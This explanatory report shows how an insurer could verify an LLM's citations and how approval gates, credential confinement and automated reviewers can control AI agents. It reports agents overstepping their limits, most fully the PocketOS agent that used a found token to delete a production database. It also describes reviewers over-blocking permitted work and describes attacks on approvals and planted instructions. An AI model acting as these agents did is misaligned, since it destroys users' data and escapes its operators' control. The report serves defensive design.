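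The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Compared with only asking for citations, VeriCite raised the average citation F1, which combines recall and precision, by 5.9 to 12.1 points. The check mainly improved the citations. When the researchers removed it for Llama 3 8B on the ambiguous questions, citation F1 fell from 77.7 to 68.9 percent, but the share of expected answers the model found stayed at 41.6 percent. The citation gains may be somewhat inflated, because TRUE is also the standard judge for ALCE's measures.

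Citation F1 also depended on the choice of judge. In a sample of 200 questions, it was 80.1 percent with TRUE, 79.2 percent with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0 percent when Llama 3 8B checked its own statements. A classifier trained for this task can therefore be a better judge than the model that wrote the answer.

### What current judges catch

Recent judges are good at checking plain facts. AtomCite examines both the extracted text and the image of each cited page. Its developers tested it on 928 citations to scanned forms, letters and reports, after corrupting many of them with a wrong page, a changed number or an invented claim. It classified about 93 percent correctly with each of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol), compared with 70.3 percent for an adapted version of ALCE's method.

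The developers also tested it on citations that models had produced. It caught 97 to 99 percent of the errors and wrongly rejected 5 to 12 percent of the correct citations. In every error it missed, the page supported part of the claim. Without the page images, the system wrongly rejected 44 to 49 percent of the correct citations, so the insurer's judge should be given the scanned invoice as well as its text.

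Legal arguments are harder to check. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and corrupted some of them. Easy corruptions replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, medium ones used another case cited in the same opinion, and hard ones kept the case but changed the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the statement. The table gives results for five of them on court opinions.

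| Model | Easy errors caught | Medium errors caught | Hard errors caught | Valid citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

On briefs, the models caught 52 to 83 percent of the hard errors. The true rates may be slightly higher, because some of the changed pages could support the statement by chance. Legal analysts agreed with the test's labels in 84 to 88 percent of the cases they reviewed.

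The models tended to accept a page because it was about the right topic. In one example, the statement quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, but the cited page described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed an invented sentence to the page. It gave a similar false assurance for about two thirds of the errors it missed. Among the missed errors where the statement included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page in 92 percent. The insurer's exact quotation check would have caught these errors before any judge saw them.

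A stricter prompt told the models to look for the quoted words and to reject pages that matched only the topic. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, this prompt raised the share of hard errors caught from 59.8 to 73.2 percent, but it also raised the share of valid citations rejected from 13.1 to 19.5 percent.

False alarms matter because most citations are usually valid. Suppose 50 of 1,000 policy citations point to the wrong clause. At the rates for GPT-5.4 with reasoning and the original prompt, the judge would catch 30 of the 50 and reject 124 valid citations. Staff who reviewed the rejected citations would find a real error in about one of every five.

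The insurer will probably get results like AtomCite's for the invoice total and results closer to Verma's for the policy. Neighbouring clauses of a policy, like neighbouring pages of a court opinion, cover the same subject in similar words but can lead to opposite decisions.

### Finding the exclusion that the pointer leaves out

Even a better judge would miss the exclusion if given only the quoted sentence, because that sentence on its own supports the conclusion that the policy covers illness.

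The insurer can have code check completeness. The same policy wording applies to thousands of claims, so staff can list the exclusions for each benefit once. Whenever the model cites the illness clause, code requires a separate statement about each listed exclusion, with its own pointer. For a statement such as "The traveller did not have the illness when booking", the local check on the doctor's note can compare the start of the illness with the booking date and return yes, no or unknown. If the model leaves out a required statement, code blocks the payment.

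The list may be incomplete, because policies can also limit a benefit through a definition many pages away. The insurer can have a model search the full wording for limits on each benefit and let staff decide which ones to add to the list.

### Whether the model used the passage

Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents without any context, and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, and in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited.

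This suggests that the model often reaches an answer first and then cites words that match it. The test cannot prove this, because the added text may also have changed how the model reached its answer. The researchers designed the documents to provoke unfaithful citations, so the 57 percent is not a general rate.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured the effect on d, the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence. When they copied values from the relevant run into the irrelevant one, the effect was

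effect = (d(after copying) − d(irrelevant)) / (d(relevant) − d(irrelevant))

An effect of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means they changed nothing.

Many components contributed to the model's decision to cite a document. An important early step was recognising a name that appeared in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about the country's capital. The internal values at the answer were not among the most decisive. The model may therefore cite a document because the names match, even if it did not get the answer from that document.

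Van Dort and Heuss restored over 90 percent of missing citations by strengthening the model components involved in citation by 20 percent. Weakening a set of these components by 40 percent removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model, and larger models may work differently. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, so their results do not show that the answers ignored the documents.

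An insurer that uses a hosted model cannot inspect the model's internal values, but it can change a passage and see whether the answer changes. For example, it could edit a test copy of the policy so that the illness clause excludes illness instead of covering it. If the model still proposes to pay and cites that clause, it is not using the clause properly. A changed decision is evidence that the model uses the clause, but does not prove that it relies on the clause in every claim.

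For a single payment, support and completeness matter more than faithfulness, because the policy justifies the payment however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness becomes important when the policy wording changes, because a model that relies on its memory of typical travel policies could keep applying a rule the insurer has dropped.

### Whether pointers help people check

The main practical argument for mandatory pointers is that they make human checking faster. Some evidence supports this for cases where the passage is directly in front of the reader. In a study described in *HoT* (2025), people judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights linking the answer to facts in the question. Highlights cut checking time by about a quarter. They helped people recognise correct answers but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

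The order of the evidence matters too. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), participants who received sentences one by one, with the most useful first, verified claims successfully 94 percent of the time. Participants who received a preselected set of sentences did so 74 percent of the time, mainly because more of them could not decide.

When the evidence is behind a link, most people do not look at it:

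- Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one.
- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with ChatGPT, where they checked most, the students hovered over about 22 percent of references and clicked on about 12 percent. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

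Citations can also raise trust without making answers more accurate. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations. The software added the citations after ChatGPT had answered, so they could not have improved the answers. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random ones from other people's questions, though they trusted answers with relevant links more than those with random ones. They checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 percent), and those who checked tended to trust the answer less. In a smaller study, *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) found that citations made Microsoft Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy to 20 users,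 who did not feel a need to check them.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on wrong ones. But displaying the evidence better may not be enough to change what people do. In a test of *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that links each claim in an answer to evidence from research papers, users trusted the model less but did not rely on it significantly less.

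Most of these participants had little to lose from a wrong answer, and claims staff who check files as their job may be more careful. The insurer should still show the full clause and its exclusions next to each statement instead of a link, and leave out the model's explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims correctly only 35 percent of the time when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. On the same kind of claim, they were right 54 percent of the time with retrieved passages and 49 percent with no help.

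### What the pipeline does when support is uncertain

AtomCite follows the rule that "uncertainty must never silently delete content or grant it false authority". It keeps a citation if the cited page supports the claim, changes the page number if a nearby page supports it instead, and removes the claim if it finds no support. If the text and the image lead to contradictory verdicts, it keeps the claim and flags it. In the test with deliberate errors, this procedure raised the share of correct citations from 34 percent to between 87 and 90 percent and kept about 92 percent of the correct claims.

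Payments need a stricter rule than removing unsupported claims, because removing a claim could delete the reason for paying while leaving the amount in place. Automatic corrections are also unreliable. When AtomCite tried to correct wrong page numbers in models' citations, it chose the right page only 51 to 59 percent of the time.

After the mechanical checks, the insurer's pipeline handles each material statement as follows:

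1. Code replaces the quoted sentence with the full clause and adds the exclusions from the insurer's list.
2. A quarantined call judges the statement against these passages, because an invoice or letter may contain planted text. It can return only "supported", "partly supported", "contradicted", "not supported" or "cannot tell".
3. If the verdict is "supported" for every material statement, the claim moves on to the approval gate.
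4. Any other verdict holds the payment and sends the claim to a person, with the statement, the clause and the verdict side by side. The judge may suggest a better passage, but code does not substitute it.
5. If the person cannot decide either, the insurer asks the traveller for the missing document. The claim stays open, because a lack of evidence in the file is not a ground for refusal until the traveller has had a chance to supply it.

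The insurer should test the judge on past claims, after replacing the cited clause in some of them with a neighbouring one. If the judge misses too many of these swaps, a person should check the policy clause in every claim, and the judge can be limited to checking simple facts such as the invoice total.

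## Approval gates that bind a decision to an action

Once every material statement about the hotel claim has support, the payment of 640 euros reaches the approval gate. A claims handler reads the file and clicks "approve", and the insurer's software sends the money. The click is a gate only if the payment cannot happen without it. If the process that runs the model can also read the key to the insurer's bank account, a mistaken or manipulated model can send the money before anyone approves it.

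Instructing a model to ask for approval does not reliably stop it from allowing dangerous actions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra to seek approval before any dangerous action, then had each model rule on 150 cases five times. The models let openly dangerous operations through in 78.1 percent of decisions. That figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request, so it overstates the risk where a person answers. Even at settings meant to make output repeatable, the five runs of a case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time, depending on the model.

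### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the following sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
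2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It searched for a key and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one request to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately and without a confirmation step. The volume held the production data.

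The volume had the same name in staging and production, according to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On the Saturday after the deletion, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane helped them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

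Cursor's own instructions and PocketOS's project settings both contained rules against destructive commands. Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

Railway's account agrees on the main facts. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Deletions through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway's public documentation described such deletions as permanent, and a Railway employee quotes it in *Postgress volume lost*, a help-forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April.

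The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. These limits restrict which projects a token can reach. Abdelwahab describes only one option as having granular permissions, a login method for third-party apps, so Crane may still have had no simple way to create a token for domains alone.

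Railway later recovered the data from its own systems. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API can now also be undone for 48 hours. Some customers of other services have recovered less of their data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

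### Keeping the key out of reach

Credential confinement would have stopped the PocketOS deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning, because the request would have failed without the token. An undo period would only have limited the damage, and an insurer cannot count on having an undo period for a bank transfer.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe three ways to confine a credential, which a company can combine:

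- **Short-lived tokens:** A trusted component issues a token for one action on one exact object, and only the component that carries out the action receives it.
- **Network restrictions:** The agent's process cannot reach the outside service at all. A proxy forwards a request only after finding a valid approval.
- **A sandbox:** The operating system blocks the agent's tools from the files and network connections that would expose the key. The tools can only ask another component to act.

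Coding agents often lack this separation. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network but typically run terminal commands where the user's credentials are accessible.

For the hotel claim, the bank key belongs in a payment component that runs under its own account on a separate machine. The pipeline may submit a proposed payment and read its status, but it is not allowed to write to the approvals table and has no general function for transferring money. The insurer also has to search configuration files, environment variables and staff laptops for copies of the key, since a forgotten copy was enough for the PocketOS agent.

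The approver's login needs the same protection. An agent that operates a claims handler's browser could click "approve" itself. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal rather than an adopted internet standard, addresses this by having approvers sign each action with a key that the approval system's operator does not hold. Approvers must also verify their identity before they can sign with the key.

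### The states of a payment

The gate is easiest to build as a state machine, a program in which every payment is in exactly one of a few states and can change state only through listed transitions.

| State | What can happen | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Code's checks pass, and code fixes the exact payment | Awaiting decision |
| Proposed | A check fails, or the rules forbid the action | Refused |
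| Awaiting decision | An authorised person approves | Approved |
| Awaiting decision | An authorised person refuses | Refused |
| Awaiting decision | Nobody answers in time | Expired |
| Approved | All final checks pass and the bank confirms the transfer | Executed |
| Approved | A final check fails | Refused |
| Approved | The time limit passes before the payment starts | Expired |

A payment cannot move directly from "proposed" to "executed", and it cannot leave any of the last three states. A corrected payment therefore starts as a new proposal. "Refused" applies only to the payment, and the traveller's claim stays open until the insurer decides it separately.

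If nobody answers a request to approve a payment, the gate has to refuse the payment. Jing's system denies any unanswered request after a fixed time. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives the same rule and adds that a blocked action should return the reason, the current state of the data and a new proposal that has not yet been executed.

### What the approval has to fix

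A log entry reading "the claims handler approved claim 20417" leaves open which amount and account the handler saw. Code therefore writes the payment out in full before anyone decides:

```json
{
  "action": "pay_claim",
  "claim": "20417",
  "payee": "ACCT-7F3A",
  "payee_version": 1,
  "amount_cents": 64000,
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

Code puts this data, called the payload, into a canonical form with a fixed field order and spacing, so that the same payment always produces the same bytes. It then hashes those bytes with SHA-256, a standard function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

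The payload identifies the payee by a placeholder, ACCT-7F3A, so someone could redirect the money without changing the hash by changing the account number behind the placeholder after the approval. To prevent this, the payload includes a version number that goes up whenever the account changes, and the payment component compares it with the version number in the vault.

When the claims handler approves, the gate signs and stores this record, with the hashes shortened here:

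```json
{
  "approval_id": "e52b90c4",
  "payload_hash": "3fa9c1d7",
  "evidence_hash": "c81d5e02",
  "rules_version": 12,
  "approver": "claims-handler-27",
  "issued_at": "2026-12-04T10:04:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-04T10:19:00Z"
}
```

| Field | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Payload hash | Someone changes the amount or payee after the decision |
| Evidence hash | Nobody can establish later which documents the approver saw, or a new document arrives before the payment |
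| Rules version | The approver decided under approval rules that the insurer has since replaced |
| Approver | The person had no authority to approve this amount |
| Expiry time | An old approval releases a payment after circumstances have changed |
| Approval number | The same approval releases two payments |

*Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a chapter of the AI security standard published by the software-security organisation OWASP, sets similar requirements. It also requires the approval request to display every parameter in full.

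A complete display helps only if it describes the real target. *Spike-Killer* (Zeng and Yang, 2026) describes an agent-assisted command that was supposed to remove one leftover startup entry from a Windows computer. It deleted the whole registry key that listed the machine's startup programs, and the entries had to be rebuilt from earlier notes. Zeng and Yang conclude that ordinary code must identify the exact object before a person approves, and must reject a target broader than the one requested. The insurer's approval screen therefore takes its text from the payload and the claim record, never from the model's summary.

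### Paying 640 euros, then trying to pay 5,000

At 10:00 the pipeline proposes the payment. Code checks it and shows the claims handler the amount, the traveller's name, the invoice total, the full illness clause and the result for each exclusion. The handler approves at 10:04. The payment component then runs this function:

```python
def release(payload, approval, now):
    require(signature_valid(approval))
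    require(approval.payload_hash == sha256(canonical(payload)))
    require(approval.evidence_hash == current_evidence_hash(payload))
    require(approval.rules_version == current_rules_version())
    require(may_approve(approval.approver, payload))
    require(now < approval.expires_at)
    require(preconditions_hold(payload))
    order = use_once(approval, payload)
    return bank.pay(order.payload, key=order.key)
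```

At 10:06 every check passes, and the bank transfers 640 euros.

Suppose `amount_cents` changes from 64000 to 500000 at 10:05, a minute after the approval, because of a bug, a compromised program or a model that followed the instruction in the letter. The payment component hashes the new payload and gets b07e44f8, but the approval contains 3fa9c1d7. The second check fails, and the payment moves to "refused". The check would also fail if the amount changed by one cent.

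If an attacker also replaced the hash in the approval, the signature would no longer match. Creating a new approval requires the signing key, which the pipeline cannot reach. The payment component sends the bank the same payload it has just hashed, so nobody can change the amount between the check and the transfer. The first version of Jing's system had that gap because it checked a description of the action instead of the file that would run. When Jing changed files after approval in seven different ways, two of the changed files ran and deleted a decoy file, but none did after the fix.

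Some relevant facts are outside the payload. The hotel might refund 300 euros at 10:05, or another program might pay the same claim. `preconditions_hold` therefore reads the claim record again and checks that the refund, the remaining cover and the list of earlier payments are unchanged. If any of these has changed, the component stops, and the pipeline prepares a new proposal for a new decision.

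### Retries and duplicate payments

If the connection breaks after the payment component sends the transfer but before the bank responds, the money may or may not have left the account. Giving up could leave the traveller unpaid, while sending the transfer again could pay them 1,280 euros in total.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the first request's result instead of paying again. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the hash of the approval record, so every retry of the same approved action carries the same key.

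The order of steps matters:

1. In a single database operation, `use_once` marks the approval as used and stores a payment order with its key. If two processes try this at the same moment, only one succeeds.
2. The component sends the order to the bank.
3. If no answer arrives, the component sends the stored order again with the same key. It does not need a fresh approval, because this is still the same payment, and the approval can no longer expire.
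4. When the bank confirms, the payment moves to "executed".

If the component crashes between the first two steps, a recovery program finds an order without a confirmation and sends it. If the component instead marked the approval as used only after the transfer, a crash between the two would leave a paid claim with an approval that still worked.

This depends on how the bank handles keys. If the bank stores them for only a day, a retry on the third day could duplicate the payment. If the bank does not support keys, the component has to look for the payment reference in the account's transactions before each retry and leave unclear cases to a person.

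An idempotency key also doesn't prevent duplicate payments when one claim receives two separate approvals. If the pipeline proposes the hotel payment twice and two handlers each approve one proposal, the records and keys differ, so the bank treats them as two payments. The database should therefore allow only one open or completed payment per claim unless someone with additional authority releases another.

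### Guarded Commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues turn this kind of gate into a general design for workflows in which an action is hard to reverse, such as merging code or publishing a translation. A component called the commit adapter is the only one that holds the credential. When a run begins, the system fixes the version of the approval policy and the portion of the approval ledger that the run may use. The ledger is a record to which programs can add entries but which they cannot rewrite. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

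1. **Coverage:** The path that the program actually took contains an approval step of the required kind. If payments above 2,000 euros need a senior approver, a junior approval on a different branch does not count.
2. **Pinning:** The decision was made under the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start.
3. **Identity:** The object about to be published or merged has the hash that the approval names. If the reviewer edits it, the record stores the hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may go out.
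4. **Safe reuse or automation:** The system may reuse an earlier decision if the policy is the same, the relevant inputs match exactly and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. It must add a new record for each reuse. A rule may replace the reviewer if the policy permits it and the rule's checks pass.

Under the second condition, a policy change during a run does not affect that run. The insurer's function above is stricter on this point because it compares the approval with the rules in force at the moment of payment. This is safer but will sometimes send an approved payment back for a second decision.

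The researchers tested the coverage check on 999 synthetic plans with three kinds of planted fault: a missing approval step, a step of the wrong kind, and a step that covered only some of the paths. The check accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This tests the algorithm but not whether an agent could get around the adapter.

They also replayed 271,035 records of past human decisions. The system reproduced the correct hash for all 252,386 records that contained the reviewed content. They then calculated how many reviews the system could have skipped and how often its decision would have differed from the recorded one.

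| Records | Reviews skipped: reuse only | Reviews skipped: reuse and rules | Different decisions: reuse only | Different decisions: reuse and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,056 code changes | 0.9% | 8.5% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 236,532 translation passages | 16.8% | 25.0% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| 1,447 writing suggestions | 72.0% | 72.0% | 27.6% | 27.6% |

The last two columns are shares of all records, including those that a person would still have reviewed. The rule for code changes skipped review when only documentation had changed, and it worked well. The translation rule skipped short passages from low-risk sources if they used the right glossary terms and had a consistent structure. It avoided another 8.21 percent of reviews but added different decisions in 5.20 percent of all records, so about

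5.20 / 8.21 ≈ 63%

of the cases it added went against what the human translator had done. Some of those translators had smoothed awkward wording or moved phrases, neither of which the rule checked. A different decision is not necessarily an error, and many of the edits may have been matters of taste. Still, a rule that contradicts people in most of the cases it handles should not replace them. An insurer could make the same mistake by automatically paying every small claim with correct arithmetic, because arithmetic does not reveal an exclusion.

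Bindschaedler and colleagues showed that the checks in Guarded Commits can be computed and that the ledger can trace a bad batch of decisions to the rule behind it. They did not compare it with an existing approval system, and their records contained no real proof of any reviewer's authority. Guarded Commits has also not been tested in deployment.

### Measured effects of separating duties

Jing's study offers more evidence about what such controls prevent. It applies separation of duties, the accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate approves or rejects them, an executor carries out only the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the record. The gate is conventional code. Replacing it with a second agent would weaken the separation, because agents can route approvals through each other.

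The benchmark has 313 cases on a Windows computer, including commands that disguise a forbidden target (for example, with an abbreviated file name) and attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval.

| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks refused | Attacks on approvals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% | – |
| Rules that match the command text | 43.6% | 0% | 7.4% |
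| Full gate with four roles | 30.8% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Full gate, executor checks the exact bytes | 30.8% | 0% | 90.3% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% | 90.3% |

Checking the exact bytes had no effect on disguised commands but stopped most of the remaining attacks on approvals. Making each approval valid only once raised the block rate for replay attempts from 77.8 to 100 percent. The approval system alone would have let through 30.8 percent of the disguised attacks, and the sandbox reduced this to 7.7 percent. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of harmless work, because it blocked some folders that the gate permitted.

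The 7.7 percent comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran 66 suitable attacks in the real sandbox, five (7.6 percent) had an effect, but they were not the five the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file on another drive, which the sandbox should have prevented. The close match between the two rates is therefore partly luck. The study also covers only one machine and one operating system, and no person took part in the approvals.

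An insurer faces fewer disguised commands than an agent with a terminal, because a payment has a handful of typed fields and code can compare each one with a record. The results on approvals apply more closely to the insurer. Jing found four defects in the system, all by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design, so the insurer should test its gate by changing a payload after approval and by using an approval twice, with a test account in place of the real bank.

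### Allow, ask or forbid

A gate that stopped every action would be unusable, so the insurer must decide which actions need a person's approval. UT Austin's slides sort actions by their consequences. Data reads and private, reversible edits run automatically. A shared but reversible change, such as a draft, triggers a notification. Emails, grades and software releases need approval of the exact action, and deletions need two people or a special emergency procedure.

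The insurer can decide most cases by asking whether it can undo the action, how much it could lose, and whether the action affects anyone outside the company.

| Action | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim's permitted fields | Allow | Changes nothing |
| Save a draft assessment | Allow | Staff can discard it |
| Request a missing document in a fixed message | Allow | Leaves the company, but code controls the text and the recipient |
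| Send the traveller a message that the model wrote | Ask | Nobody can recall it, and it may contain a false promise |
| Pay 640 euros to the account in the claim record | Ask | Hard to reverse |
| Pay more than 2,000 euros | Ask two people | Hard to reverse, larger loss |
| Pay an account that is not in the claim record | Forbid | The pipeline has no legitimate need to do this |
| Delete a claim or change the approval rules | Forbid | Could destroy evidence or remove the gate |

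"Forbid" here means that the pipeline cannot take the action, though staff can still delete a claim through another system. If an approver could override the ban with a click, the action would effectively be an "ask" action.

A rough calculation can set the amount at which a person should review a payment. If a review costs c, a share p of payments is wrong, and reviewers catch a share q of the wrong ones, reviewing a payment of amount A is worthwhile when

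p × q × A > c

If a review costs 3 euros, one payment in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, the threshold is 3 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 600 euros, so the hotel payment would go to a person. The catch rate q is the hardest value to estimate, and reviewers may catch far fewer errors than the insurer assumes. The formula also treats errors as random, but a dishonest claimant who learns the threshold can submit two claims of 590 euros each. The insurer should therefore apply the threshold to each customer's total over a period and also send a random sample of smaller payments for review.

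### What agent products ask users to approve

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen ask users to approve individual operations while the agent works, 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. The products differ widely in what they put in front of the user:

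| Product | What limits the agent or needs approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | File changes, terminal commands and outside calls, unless the user has chosen "always allow" |
| Cursor | Commands as they run; Plan Mode is meant to keep the agent read-only until the user approves |
| Codex | Works in a container without network access by default |
| Aider | Provides no sandbox |
| GitHub with the Copilot agent | The proposed code change, before it joins the protected version |
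| Railway's own agent | Destructive operations, which wait for the user's review before taking effect |

Most of these prompts sort actions by technical type. According to Wang and colleagues, a single request to Claude Code to reorganise a login module can lead to dozens of prompts, and a harmless file change may look much like a dangerous one. The "always allow" option spares the user repeated prompts but widens the agent's permissions, and only two of the 21 products offered any way to narrow them again. GitHub's and Railway's approach is closer to what is needed for approving payments, because the user reviews a finished change rather than each step towards it.

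None of the agent products that Bindschaedler and colleagues examined met all four of their conditions. Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT's workspace agents ask before a tool runs, but they leave no approval record that the component carrying out the action could check. GitHub ties an approval to the state of the code change, but not to the policy version or the evidence the reviewer saw. An insurer that builds its pipeline on one of these products must therefore still write its own payment gate. The product's approval prompts do not cover a call that the insurer's own code makes to the bank.

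## How well people and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions

The approval gate stops the 640 euros from leaving without a recorded decision, but the person who decides can still approve the wrong payment. Reviewers also become less attentive as requests accumulate, an effect called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource and compares a guard that sends five actions a day to a person with one that sends 500. The second guard can have the worse outcome because its routine requests use up the attention needed to catch a dangerous one.

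Some developers therefore use an automated reviewer, a separate model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Most of the evidence on both human and automated reviewers comes from coding agents, which run terminal commands and change files rather than make payments.

### One dangerous command in a session

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer called auto mode the default for most subscribers to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

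The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked it in 937 (89 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Session length made no difference to auto mode.

If both the tester and auto mode had needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone, so an inattentive person adds almost no protection beyond that of a good classifier.

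In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure does not by itself prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain terminal commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

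The experiment has several limitations. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic sells the product it was assessing. The commands it tested were plainly dangerous, the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also does not report whether it randomized the position of the planted command. If it did not, differences between testers with short and long sessions could explain part of the decline.

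An earlier evaluation by Anthropic used 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed nine of them (17 percent). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

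### Actions that are dangerous only in context

An independent test found much higher miss rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership.

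The reviewers approved 54 percent (Claude Code), 93 percent (Codex) and 80 percent (Qwen Code) of the actions outside the permitted scope. They also blocked 37, 10 and 31 percent of the permitted ones. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones, although the samples were small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code.

The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output, so a careful person with the same information could have missed them too. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

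| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added statements came from the same rules that defined the correct answers, so this is a best case. Stronger reviewing models brought no comparable gain. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to judge any request that reached Claude Code's second review stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

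Stating the scope also changed what the agents proposed. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the scope in the request, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

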